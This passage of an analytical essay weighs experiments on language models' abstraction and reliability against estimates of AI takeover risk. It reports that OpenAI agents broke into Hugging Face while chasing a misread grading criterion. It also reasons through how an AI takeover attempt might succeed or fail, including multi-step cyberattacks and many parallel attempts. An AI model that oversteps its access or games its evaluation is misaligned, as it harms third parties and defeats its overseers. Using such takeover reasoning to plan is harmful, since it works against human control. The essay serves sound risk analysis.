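The comparison put GPT-4 at somewhat of a disadvantage, because people saw colored pictures and GPT-4 got text. A square is much easier to spot in a picture than in rows of digits. Still, the competition programs also worked from text, so the format alone doesn't explain GPT-4's score. Moskvichev and colleagues concluded that people have abilities to generalize concepts that are "not yet captured by AI systems," which was a fair description of the systems of May 2023.

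### Altered alphabets

The next dispute was about analogies between strings of letters. If a b c d becomes a b c e, what does i j k l become? Most people answer i j k m. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on many problems like this.

But the ordinary alphabet appears all over the internet, so GPT-3 might have relied on familiar sequences. A counterfactual task can test for this by requiring the same reasoning under unfamiliar conditions. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tested GPT-4 and three other models on a range of such tasks. The models mostly did better than chance but worse than under the usual conditions. Damian Hodel and Jevin West then used made-up alphabets to test GPT-3's analogies in *Response* (2023).

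In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) ran the largest version, with 263 people and three GPT models. In one problem, the letters b and u have swapped places in the alphabet, and the prompt lists the new order. If a u c d becomes a u c e, then i j k l becomes i j k m, as it would in the normal alphabet. A string ending in t would be trickier, because the next letter is now b instead of u.

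People got 75% of the simplest problems right. On the 2,140 such problems given to the models, GPT-3 got 49% right, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about as well with strange alphabets as with the normal one, while the models did much worse. The gap narrowed on the hardest problems because people got most of them wrong too, scoring 26% to GPT-4's 20%.

Lewis and Mitchell also used three-by-three grids of digits with one entry missing. In an easy one, the rows are 2 2 2, 5 5 5 and 6 6 blank. On the standard version, where the blank is always at the bottom right, GPT-4 scored 81% and people scored 72%. When the blank could be anywhere, GPT-4 fell to 48% and people scored 77%. Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference to either score. GPT-4 evidently relied on the blank being in its usual place, which is unexpected in a good reasoner.

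In April 2024, Webb, Holyoak and Lu had published *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, a reply to an earlier version of the alphabet study. They argued that the altered alphabets mainly test counting, since solving a problem requires knowing each letter's position in a list of 26, and that language models count badly. They gave 120 problems to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code, and it did about as well as people. It used the code only to look up the letters' positions.

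This reply is partly convincing, since someone can be bad at counting and good at analogies. But Lewis and Mitchell had checked that the models could usually name the letter before or after a given one in the new alphabets, so counting may not have been the only difficulty. The counting explanation also doesn't obviously account for the results with the moved blank, because finding a pattern in the grid takes no counting.

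Lewis and Mitchell left reasoning models for later work, and nobody appears to have published scores for current models on these problems. Current models routinely run code, so they should do well if Webb's account is right.

### Oliver's smaller kiwis

Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple ran a third set of tests. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), they added irrelevant facts to problems from a popular benchmark of more than 8,000 grade-school word problems. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but a model misled by the remark about size subtracts five and answers 185. According to *DIMSUM* (2025), even o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, failed on this kind of problem.

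Mitchell still relied on these tests in her June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, where she wrote that all the models did substantially worse with the irrelevant facts. She dated the finding to 2025, but the study first appeared in October 2024, so the models it tested were at least 20 months old when her essay came out.

Newer tests find the same weakness, though mostly in smaller or older models. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) rebuilt the Apple test with irrelevant sentences written by Claude Opus 4.7 and found that these sentences lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points. Neutral filler containing a number lowered it by five to seven points. Filler without digits made no detectable difference, which suggests that the models tend to use stray numbers and that irrelevance itself does little harm. The study also intervened in its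 models' internal states, which outsiders generally can't do with the leading commercial systems.

*DAGGER* (2026) tested math problems in Bangla. Reasoning models lost 14 to 20 points when the problems contained distracting facts, much less than some ordinary models, one of which fell from 54% to 13%. The best reasoning model tested was a small one, Qwen 3-8B. *BanglaMATH* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, two widely used models of 2025, were also easily distracted by one to four irrelevant details. Developers have far less Bangla than English text to train on, so these results may exaggerate the problem in English.

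Language models show a related weakness on word problems that straightforward arithmetic can't answer. The classic example describes a ship carrying sheep and goats and asks for the captain's age. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025) found that o3 and GPT-5 gave acceptable answers to about 98% of ordinary word problems. On a classic set of problems that require some thought about the real situation, GPT-5 scored only 80%, up from 51% for GPT-3.5. o3 also answered 29% of the nonsensical problems as if they could be solved.

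These studies support the claim that irrelevant facts still mislead some models, which is narrower than the claim in Mitchell's essay. None of the studies reports how the strongest models of late 2026 perform. Testing those models on the kiwi problem about Oliver wouldn't reveal much, because the problem is so famous that it was probably in their training data.

### o3 and the original ARC

In December 2024, Chollet and colleagues tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, on 100 unpublished ARC puzzles. It solved 76% at a low-effort setting and 88% at a high-effort one. That year's ARC Prize competition had offered $600,000 for any program that exceeded 85% on a similar set, and the best entry got about 54%. People had averaged 64% on a somewhat easier public set. Chollet, who had designed the test partly to expose the limits of such systems, called the result "a genuine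 breakthrough."

o3's ARC score counted against the view that GPT-4's failures showed a lasting limit on language models. It came only 19 months after the first ConceptARC scores. o3 had an advantage that most people lack, since OpenAI had trained it on the public ARC puzzles. Chollet published those puzzles for practice, so this wasn't cheating, but it makes the score weaker evidence of how o3 would handle something completely new.

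Mitchell's *Essays and Book Reviews* page lists a March 20, 2025 *Science* column, "Artificial Intelligence Learns to Reason." She responded to o3 in more detail with an experiment.

### Right answers from unintended rules

Mitchell has long worried that a system can get the right answer for the wrong reason. In The Yale Review, she describes a neural network that classified photos of skin lesions very accurately. It was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the photo contained a ruler, because doctors had more often photographed malignant lesions beside one. The network was using a shortcut, much as BERT had with the word "not."

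Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, looked for shortcuts in ConceptARC. The team, which included Mitchell, gave all 480 test grids to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model had one guess per grid and also had to state its rule in words. o3 got 77% of the grids right, Gemini 66% and Claude 60%, compared with 73% for people. (People had averaged 91% in 2023, when they had three guesses.)

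The team then classified the rules by hand. In one puzzle, the solver sees a row of colors and has to output the middle one. A person wrote, more or less, "pick the middle color." Claude's rule was to find the values that appear least often and return the second smallest. That rule depends on the numbers the designers had arbitrarily assigned to the colors in the text version. It works for the row 3, 5, 7, but for 3, 7, 5 it returns 5 instead of the middle value, 7.

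With access to programming tools, o3 and Gemini based about 27% of their correct answers on unintended or wrong rules. The figure was about 19% for Claude and 7% for people. Beger and colleagues found that a model's stated rule matched the grid it produced in over 90% of the cases they checked, so the stated rules are probably a decent guide to what the models did.

The gap between o3 and people may be smaller than those percentages suggest. With tools, o3 solved 75.6% of the grids, so it reached the right answer by an intended rule on at most 55% of them. People did so on between 54% and 68%. The range is wide because the team couldn't classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers. The true figure is probably near the upper end, but people's advantage is at most about 13 points.

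The comparison may be unfair because the people saw pictures and had no numbers to misuse. Beger and colleagues admit that people might take the same shortcuts if they worked from text. They answer that others had used scores on this text format to claim that models reason with humanlike abstractions, and they're right that a score can't establish that. But an unintended rule that fits every example isn't a mistake, since nothing in the puzzle rules it out.

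The models did far worse when they received pictures. o3 solved 6% of the grids, or 29% when it could use programming tools. It stated an intended rule for 40% of them but then often failed to draw the answer, so here the score understated its grasp of the rules.

In a small follow-up similar to the altered-alphabet tests, the team also gave GPT-5.2 public ARC puzzles with the digits replaced by symbols such as "&" and "@," which leaves the puzzles logically unchanged. Over two runs, the model's score fell from about 79% to 65% on the original ARC, and from about 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor. The team suspects that training on ARC puzzles had made the model too dependent on the usual digits. Symbols may also be harder for a model to read as a grid. Beger and colleagues call the study preliminary.

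### Harder tests and higher scores

While Mitchell's group examined how models solve the old puzzles, scores on newer tests rose very fast. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs the ARC tests, has published two successors to the original, now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format with harder rules. ARC-AGI-3 puts the solver in unfamiliar game-like environments, where it has to learn the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all the environments.

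| Test | Earlier best score | Score of GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (May 2025) | 95.0% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% (March 2026) | 62.7% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% |

The 95.0% comes from OpenAI's own table for GPT-6 Astra, so it deserves a little less trust than the ARC-AGI-3 scores, which the foundation measured itself. The foundation reported two ARC-AGI-3 scores for Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. They differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what it sees and remembers. The 62.7% came from the foundation's Standard harness, which treats every company's model alike, so it is the number to compare with earlier scores. The 99.9% came from a harness that let Astra use features OpenAI had designed for managing a long record of past moves.

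The lower score is a better guide to how Astra compares with other models under equal conditions, and the higher one to what a customer could get from Astra with OpenAI's software around it. The jump from 0.50% to 62.7% took about six months, whereas models did poorly on the original ARC for five years before o3.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level math problems from the research group Epoch AI. The scores of 5% and nearly 98% aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch found errors in many FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43, but the corrections can't account for such a large rise. Astra then solved the only problem in the set that no AI had yet solved, and Epoch said the tier could no longer separate the best models, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

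Mitchell warns that benchmark scores can mislead because of contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies in a model's training data. She gives the example of GPT-4, which did extremely well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. The problem also applies to ConceptARC, which has been online since 2023, so o3's training data may have included some of the puzzles it solved in 2025.

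Contamination is a poor explanation for the ARC-AGI-3 result, though, because the foundation doesn't publish the environments it uses for official scores. OpenAI probably trained Astra on similar games, but that would be practice, which also helps people on tests, and the model would still have to learn the rules of each new environment.

### What is still jagged

In her 2026 essay, Mitchell uses the phrase "jagged intelligence" to describe how AI performs strongly on some problems but fails surprisingly on similar ones. A person who can do calculus can almost always add fractions, but she argues that an AI system's skill at one task is a much worse guide to its skill at another. She writes that these strange failures "have not gone away as these systems have progressed."

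The most direct recent test is by Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*. They reasoned that someone who has really grasped the rule of an ARC puzzle can do more with it than produce one grid. So they added five tasks for each of 400 puzzles from the original ARC:

- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether five new examples follow it
- invent a valid example
- repair a broken one
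- work backward from an "after" grid to a possible "before" grid

The team tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5. The models solved 63 to 89% of the puzzles on the standard task, but passed all five extra tasks on only 21 to 58%. Claude and Gemini had about the same standard score, but Gemini's rate of passing all five extra tasks was about 21 percentage points higher. On 50 new puzzles the team made by hand, the models passed all five tasks only 1 to 8% of the time.

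Several things inflate the drop in those last figures. A model that passes each task 85% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 44% of the time (0.85⁵). The models also ran mostly on low-effort settings. More importantly, no group of ordinary people took the five tasks, and many people who could solve the puzzles couldn't write a working program. The team kept a new puzzle if at least one of two or three colleagues solved the standard version, but that doesn't show how people would score on the five tasks.

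Beger and colleagues also report that models contradict their own rules. When a model had written a correct program but got another task wrong, its wrong answer agreed with the program only 21% of the time. That figure was bound to be low, since a correct program will disagree with almost any wrong answer. The result still shows that a model can write the right rule in one session and break it in another.

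Some of this is plain unreliability. On 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had fully passed, testing with five different tasks exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, and repeating a single task five times exposed one in 20.2%, so most of the failures would have appeared without varying the tasks. When the team drew ten new versions of the tasks for each puzzle, GPT-5.4 failed at least once on 15 of the 20.

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) used a program to generate 1,600 new puzzles for the 16 ConceptARC concepts, so training data contamination isn't a worry. They tested only open-weight models. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the test grids right. It did well on puzzles about finding the center (83%) and badly on counting (33%), although people find both concepts easy.

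Each of these puzzles has ten test grids, and even the best model solved all ten on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues rightly take this as a sign of inconsistency. But if a model that is right 63% of the time made its errors at random, it would get all ten right only about 1% of the time. So for a good share of the puzzles, the best models seem to have found a rule that works every time. The models' internal states also show that they had formed abstractions, though often not the ones the designers had in mind. They grouped puzzles by the operation involved, such as recoloring or moving an object, even when the puzzles looked very different, rather than mainly by the designers' concepts, such as "inside and outside."

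So the leading models of early 2026 were jagged, as were good open models after that. Neither study included GPT-6 Astra or its closest rivals, but Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show that its performance can still depend heavily on the software around it.

### The record so far

The skeptics' experiments mostly described the models of their day correctly. The table shows whether each claim also holds for later models, up to the strongest of late 2026. It includes a 2022 prediction by LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence." Like LeCun's five-year bet in Toronto, this prediction is about how far the technology can advance, but it has no deadline.

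| Claim | Who made it | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is far worse than people at simple grid puzzles | Moskvichev and colleagues, 2023 | Refuted for text | o3 outscored people on the same puzzles in 2025 |
| AI does much worse when the puzzles are pictures | Beger and colleagues, 2025 | Untested on the strongest 2026 models | The evidence comes from o3 and its contemporaries |
| Models' analogies break down in strange alphabets | Lewis and Mitchell, 2024 | Untested on reasoning models | GPT-4 matched people once it could run code |
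| Irrelevant facts badly disrupt simple arithmetic | Mitchell in The Yale Review, 2026, citing Apple's tests | Narrowed | Recent evidence covers mostly small or older models |
| High ARC scores overstate humanlike abstraction | Beger and colleagues, 2025 | Standing | Models of early 2026 often failed related tasks, though nobody has a human score for those |
| Strange failures persist as AI improves | Mitchell in The Yale Review, 2026 | Standing for models of early 2026 | The newest models haven't taken the same tests |
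| Training on language alone will never approximate human intelligence | LeCun and Browning, 2022 | Untested | Leading models also learn from images and from trial and error |

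## Whether doubts about understanding should lower risk estimates

If the skeptics are right that language models don't understand the world as people do, this weakness could lower or raise the risk from AI. It could delay the arrival of AI capable enough to threaten humanity, or make an AI's long plans fail. But it could also make AI systems less reliable, and so harder to keep in line with human values, or lead people to trust a system with work it can't do.

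### Carlsmith's six steps

Writing the risk as a product of conditional probabilities helps separate these effects. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) does this for the risk that AI systems seek power and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. The last column, which is not from Carlsmith, lists how weak understanding might change each number.

| Step | Carlsmith's probability | Effect of weak understanding |
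|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that is highly capable, makes plans, and models what power would get it | 65% | Lower, if such AI needs better understanding |
| They have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | Perhaps slightly lower, since unreliable systems are less useful |
| AI that never seeks power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that does but looks worth deploying | 40% | Higher, because brittle systems misbehave in unfamiliar situations |
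| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Higher, if people misjudge what they deploy |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | Lower if long plans fail, higher if people have handed over too much |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | None |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith called his estimate "highly-unstable," and about a year later he raised it to more than 10%.

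In a shorter chain with invented numbers, suppose there is a 50% chance that people build dangerous AI by some date, a 40% chance that it then seeks power in ways nobody intended, and a 30% chance that people then fail to stop it. The risk is 6%. A skeptic who thinks that weak understanding will delay dangerous AI might halve the first number, which halves the risk to 3%. But if the AI is also brittle, developers will find it harder to train, and people may rely on it where they shouldn't. If the other two numbers rise to 50% and 40% for these reasons, the risk rises to 5%.

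| Illustration | People build dangerous AI | It seeks power | People fail to stop it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 6% |
| Late, but no longer brittle | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 3% |
| Late and still brittle | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 5% |
| On time and brittle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 10% |
| Late and brittle, and half of its otherwise successful plans fail | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5% |

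The second and third probabilities apply only to worlds in which people have already built dangerous AI. If AI can't be dangerous until it understands the world well, the AI in those worlds understands it, and there is no reason to raise the later probabilities to account for brittleness. The risk is then 3%. If AI can be dangerous while understanding very little, there is no reason to expect poor understanding to cause a delay, and the risk rises to 10%. The 5% figure requires a middle case, in which poor understanding slows developers down but they eventually work around it without fixing it.

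A delay by itself also reduces only the risk of catastrophe before a given date. Carlsmith chose 2070 so that many of his readers would live to see whether he was right, and he notes that his main arguments don't depend on when the systems arrive. The extra time lowers the overall risk if people use it to make AI safer.

So a skeptic can't get from "it doesn't really understand" to "it isn't dangerous" without showing that danger requires understanding.

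### Competence without comprehension

The standard reply to the skeptics is that risk depends on what a system can do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, called ability without understanding "competence without comprehension." Termites build elaborate mounds although no termite understands the design, and Dennett thought that evolution had produced most of the competence in nature this way. Similarly, an AI agent that steals a company's data does the same harm whether or not it has a concept of a company.

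Carlsmith's argument is mostly compatible with this reply. He requires an AI to outperform the best humans only at "some set of tasks" that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion, so it could be bad at everything else. He also requires that its model of the world represent the effects of gaining power with "reasonable accuracy." This is close to what Mitchell and Krakauer mean by understanding, since they emphasize internal models of cause and effect. A dangerous AI would therefore need some of what skeptics call understanding, and they can fairly doubt that AI has it. But doubts about bodies, feelings and what it is like to be tickled don't affect any of the six steps.

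Cyberattacks are a good test of the reply, because an attack either works or doesn't. The UK's AI Security Institute tests AI on a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. By May 2026, AI had completed all 32 steps in 6 of 10 runs. Researchers could measure this without settling whether language models understand anything, which was still in dispute.

If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a 60% chance of finishing would mean a success rate of about 98.4% at each step (0.6^(1/32)). That is hard to reconcile with the idea that systems without humanlike understanding must fail at long plans. But ten runs are few, and the true completion rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. A real network may also be harder to attack than a simulated one, because its owners may notice and respond. The result supports Dennett's side on cyberattacks, a field where a computer can check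 success automatically and developers can give a model a lot of practice.

### Plans that have never worked before

Skeptics can answer that taking over the world would be very different from a practice exercise. No training data contains a successful takeover by AI, so an AI attempting one would face largely unfamiliar tasks. People would change their defenses as they learned of the attack, and one conspicuous mistake might ruin the plan. Mitchell writes in The Yale Review that today's systems "perform extremely well until, often unexpectedly, they don't," and that they struggle with tasks that differ enough from their training data.

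The best argument for letting doubts about understanding lower risk estimates is that errors compound over long plans. If an AI completes a 32-step plan 60% of the time, and any error makes a plan fail, it would complete a plan ten times as long only 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰).

But not every error is fatal, since a competent agent can notice that a step has failed and try something else. Many agents could also try many plans. A hundred independent attempts, each with a 0.6% chance of success, would have about a 45% chance of at least one success. The skeptics can reply that the attempts wouldn't be independent, because the first few failures would alert people, and copies of one model would tend to fail in the same places.

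Both replies depend on how reliable AI is at long tasks, and on whether its failures are random or concentrated in things it can't do at all. METR has evidence on both questions.

### The gap between 50% and 80%

METR measures how AI models' success rates fall as tasks get longer. It timed skilled professionals on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then had AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a person needs, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says this isn't how long the model works by itself, since models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

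The formula that METR (2026) gave in a March post is equivalent to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter than h.

A model's time horizon can be much shorter at higher success rates. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those figures imply a slope β of about 0.58, at which the 90% horizon would be about seven minutes and the 99% horizon about seven seconds.

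The seven-second figure deserves little trust. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Still, the curve illustrates why Marcus complains in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that we can't learn anything about reliable performance from a 50% success rate.

The true gap between the 50% and 80% horizons may be smaller than METR's curve suggests, partly because models occasionally fail very easy tasks. Fitting those failures flattens the curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. METR found that if Claude Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon would have nearly doubled. Other reasonable curves reduce the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and increase the 80% horizons by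 up to 100%. If both of the largest corrections applied to Opus 4.5, its 50% horizon would be about 3.5 times its 80% horizon, instead of 11 times.

The longest time horizons are the least certain. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR says its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

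METR also found that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This supports the skeptics' case, because trying again doesn't help with a task the model can never do. If a plan needs ten different tasks of this kind, with no way around any of them, the chance that the model can do all ten is about 2% ((2/3)¹⁰), even with unlimited retries. An AI that knew its own weaknesses could choose a plan that avoided them, but Mitchell notes that today's systems lack a good sense of when they should be confident.

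METR's tasks are also more forgiving than the real world. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* repeats limitations that METR's researchers had listed themselves. None of the tasks involves other agents, whether partners or opponents, and very few penalize mistakes. An AI attempting a takeover would face opponents and serious consequences for its mistakes, so the tests leave out much of what would make a takeover difficult.

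Data from inside AI companies suggest that AI's time horizons on real work are much shorter than METR's chart implies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam used data that OpenAI and Google had released about their own staff's use of AI. He puts the 80% horizon on real research tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests, and about 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the difference comes from whose work is timed, since an expert who knows a project may work up to ten times as fast as the newcomers METR hires. Even after a full tenfold correction, the real horizons are three or four times shorter than the chart implies.

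### Whether the gap is only a delay

If AI keeps improving, low reliability today may mean only that high reliability comes later. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% horizon and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The 80% horizons have followed a similar trend, and METR expects the same at higher levels of reliability.

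Opus 4.5's 80% horizon would reach its current 50% horizon after about 3.4 doublings, which would take about ten months at the fast rate or two years at the slow one. Reaching the same length at 99% reliability would take about 11 doublings, or between three and seven years. These figures assume that the curve keeps its shape and the trend continues, and the 99% figure also relies on a part of the curve that nobody has tested properly. But if they are even roughly right, unreliability would delay the danger by less than a generation.

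Forecasters have tended to expect slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, the public and people with unusually good forecasting records to predict the best 80% horizon at the end of 2026, and each group's median forecast was between 3 and 3.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives 1.5 hours as the best figure when the survey began on April 20. On May 8, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, whose 80% horizon Naam puts at about four hours. Even if Naam rounded up generously, the model had already come close to the forecasts for December.

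METR estimates that Anthropic, one of the leading companies, is also improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR spent August to late October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarizes its conclusions. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

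This weakens the case for a long delay, but only for well-defined tasks. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's chart would predict. If that continues, the gap between tests and messy work will keep widening, and the estimated delay of a few years will be too short. Redwood Research, which has no wish to play down the risk, also expects uneven progress. Its *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026, models will have 50% horizons of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, while their 90% horizons will be closer to hours or days.

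A model like that might finish a project that would take a programmer several years, then fail at a task that would take an afternoon. It would be poorly suited to carrying out a takeover alone, but companies would have strong reasons to give it important work.

### Machine stupidity

Mitchell has long worried about companies giving important work to machines that can't do it well enough. In her 2019 book, *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, she quotes the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who is far more afraid of machine stupidity than of machine intelligence. He argues that a machine can make many good decisions and then fail spectacularly in a rare situation that its training data didn't contain.

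She made the same argument in a podcast interview with Harris (2021), *Existential risk from AI*. She called a superintelligence that threatens humanity a "very distant kind of risk," though not an impossible one, and said that giving autonomy to machines with no intelligence was "much more of a threat." Her examples included stock market flash crashes and autonomous weapons. She was alarmed that a group of technologists, including Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, thought such weapons were almost ready to deploy.

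An AI system's weak understanding makes people more likely to trust it when they shouldn't, because its errors are so unlike ours. Mitchell described self-driving cars that mistake a picture of a person on the back of a bus for a pedestrian. She told Harris that she would be more impressed by AI if it failed in more human ways, since she would then know better when to trust it. People have long experience of how other people fail and have built checks around those failures, but they know much less about how machines fail.

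Mitchell was also pessimistic about how quickly people would learn. When Harris asked whether society would adapt in time, she answered, "No. I mean, it's already shown that we can't," and cited disinformation on social media. Two years later in Toronto, she gave society's resilience as a reason not to fear extinction. The two views are compatible if society adapts too slowly to prevent harm but quickly enough to survive it. Still, her pessimism about adaptation is a reason to raise estimates of the chance that people fail to stop a dangerous system.

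It is less clear whether machine stupidity could by itself cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith distinguishes passive damage, such as that from a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown, from damage done by an agent that works against the people trying to contain it. Passive damage can still be hard to clean up, as radioactive contamination is. Most harm from stupid machines would be passive, and people could switch the machine off and start repairs. In the flash crash of May 2010, for example, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within an hour.

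The exception is a machine that controls something capable of ending civilization within minutes. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm. If the Soviet Union had connected the system directly to its own missiles, a machine with no intelligence might have started a nuclear war. Even a nuclear war might not have been an existential catastrophe, since many people would probably have survived, though nobody knows whether they could have rebuilt.

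Mitchell presents unintelligent machines and superintelligence as two separate worries, but the same system can be very capable in one respect and foolish in another. OpenAI's agents were good enough at hacking to break into Hugging Face, and they did it largely because they made a false assumption about how their test was graded. Poor understanding helped cause that attack and didn't stop it from succeeding.

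Carlsmith's product covers only AI that seeks power, so any risk from machines' stupidity must be added to it. In the earlier illustration, a skeptic cut the risk from 6% to 3% because machines understand so little. If that skeptic also saw a 1% chance that a badly designed machine would start a war from which civilization never recovered, the total would be about 4%.

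## Standards of evidence and the charge of distraction

Carlsmith's probabilities are one careful person's judgments, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check them against. Mitchell considers extinction scenarios speculation without scientific grounding, and thinks talking about them draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing. Benchmark scores can't settle either complaint, because the complaints are about how people should reason and what they should discuss.

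### The 81 researchers

In the spring of 2023, a claim circulated that half of AI researchers believed there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction. Tristan Harris, a campaigner against social media companies, used it in a popular online talk, and Tegmark repeated it in Time. Mitchell fact-checked it in her newsletter.

The number came from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which questioned people who had recently published at two big machine learning conferences. According to Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, 738 people replied, or 17% of those invited. Of these, 162 gave a probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." Mitchell pointed out that only 81 put it at 10% or higher.

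The objection that 81 people is very few is the weakest part of the criticism. If the 162 were a random sample of AI researchers, the true share would probably be within eight percentage points of 50%. The other respondents did not skip the question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the group randomly assigns respondents different versions of a question, and that in 2023, 96% of the people who saw a typical question answered it.

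Nonresponse is a bigger problem. If the people who didn't reply were half as likely as respondents to say 10% or more, the share among everyone invited would be about 29%.

The popular version also changed the question. A respondent might have imagined a future in which everyone is alive but machines make all the important decisions, which would be terrible but wouldn't mean that AI had killed us all. AI Impacts concedes that some respondents' written comments mentioned outcomes other than extinction, and that it doesn't know how much of the probability is for extinction itself.

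Another 149 people answered a broader version, about AI causing the same outcome in any way. Their median was 5%, half the 10% median for the narrower question, which Harris and Tegmark quoted. The two medians are inconsistent if taken literally, since a disaster caused by losing control of AI is also a disaster caused by AI. But different people answered each version, and because people like round numbers, a few answers can move a median from 5% to 10%.

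Techdirt also objects to the survey's sponsors, who include organizations that worry about extinction by AI. That is a good reason to check the methods, which critics could do because AI Impacts had released the anonymized answers.

### The same statistic three years later

AI Impacts then invited authors from six publication venues instead of two. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported answers from 2,778 people, about 15% of those invited. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The median answer to the general question was 5%.

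The newest survey dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the details. The researchers sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and analyzed 1,580 of them. The median answer had risen to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question combined, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

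The statistic that Mitchell debunked is now roughly true of the people who answered. It still can't be applied to "AI researchers" in general, because nine in ten of those invited didn't reply, and it still isn't about extinction alone. The answers also predate the Hugging Face attack and the other events of 2026, so they may understate how worried the same people are today. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less than they used to.

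Worried people may have been more likely to reply. AI Impacts tries to prevent this by paying respondents and describing the topic vaguely, as "the future of AI progress" in 2023. It also looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median answer in 2023 was 5%, the same as for the whole group.

This is good evidence that activists didn't produce the result, but it also casts some doubt on the number. People who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. If thinking about a question changes the answers so little, they may not contain much information.

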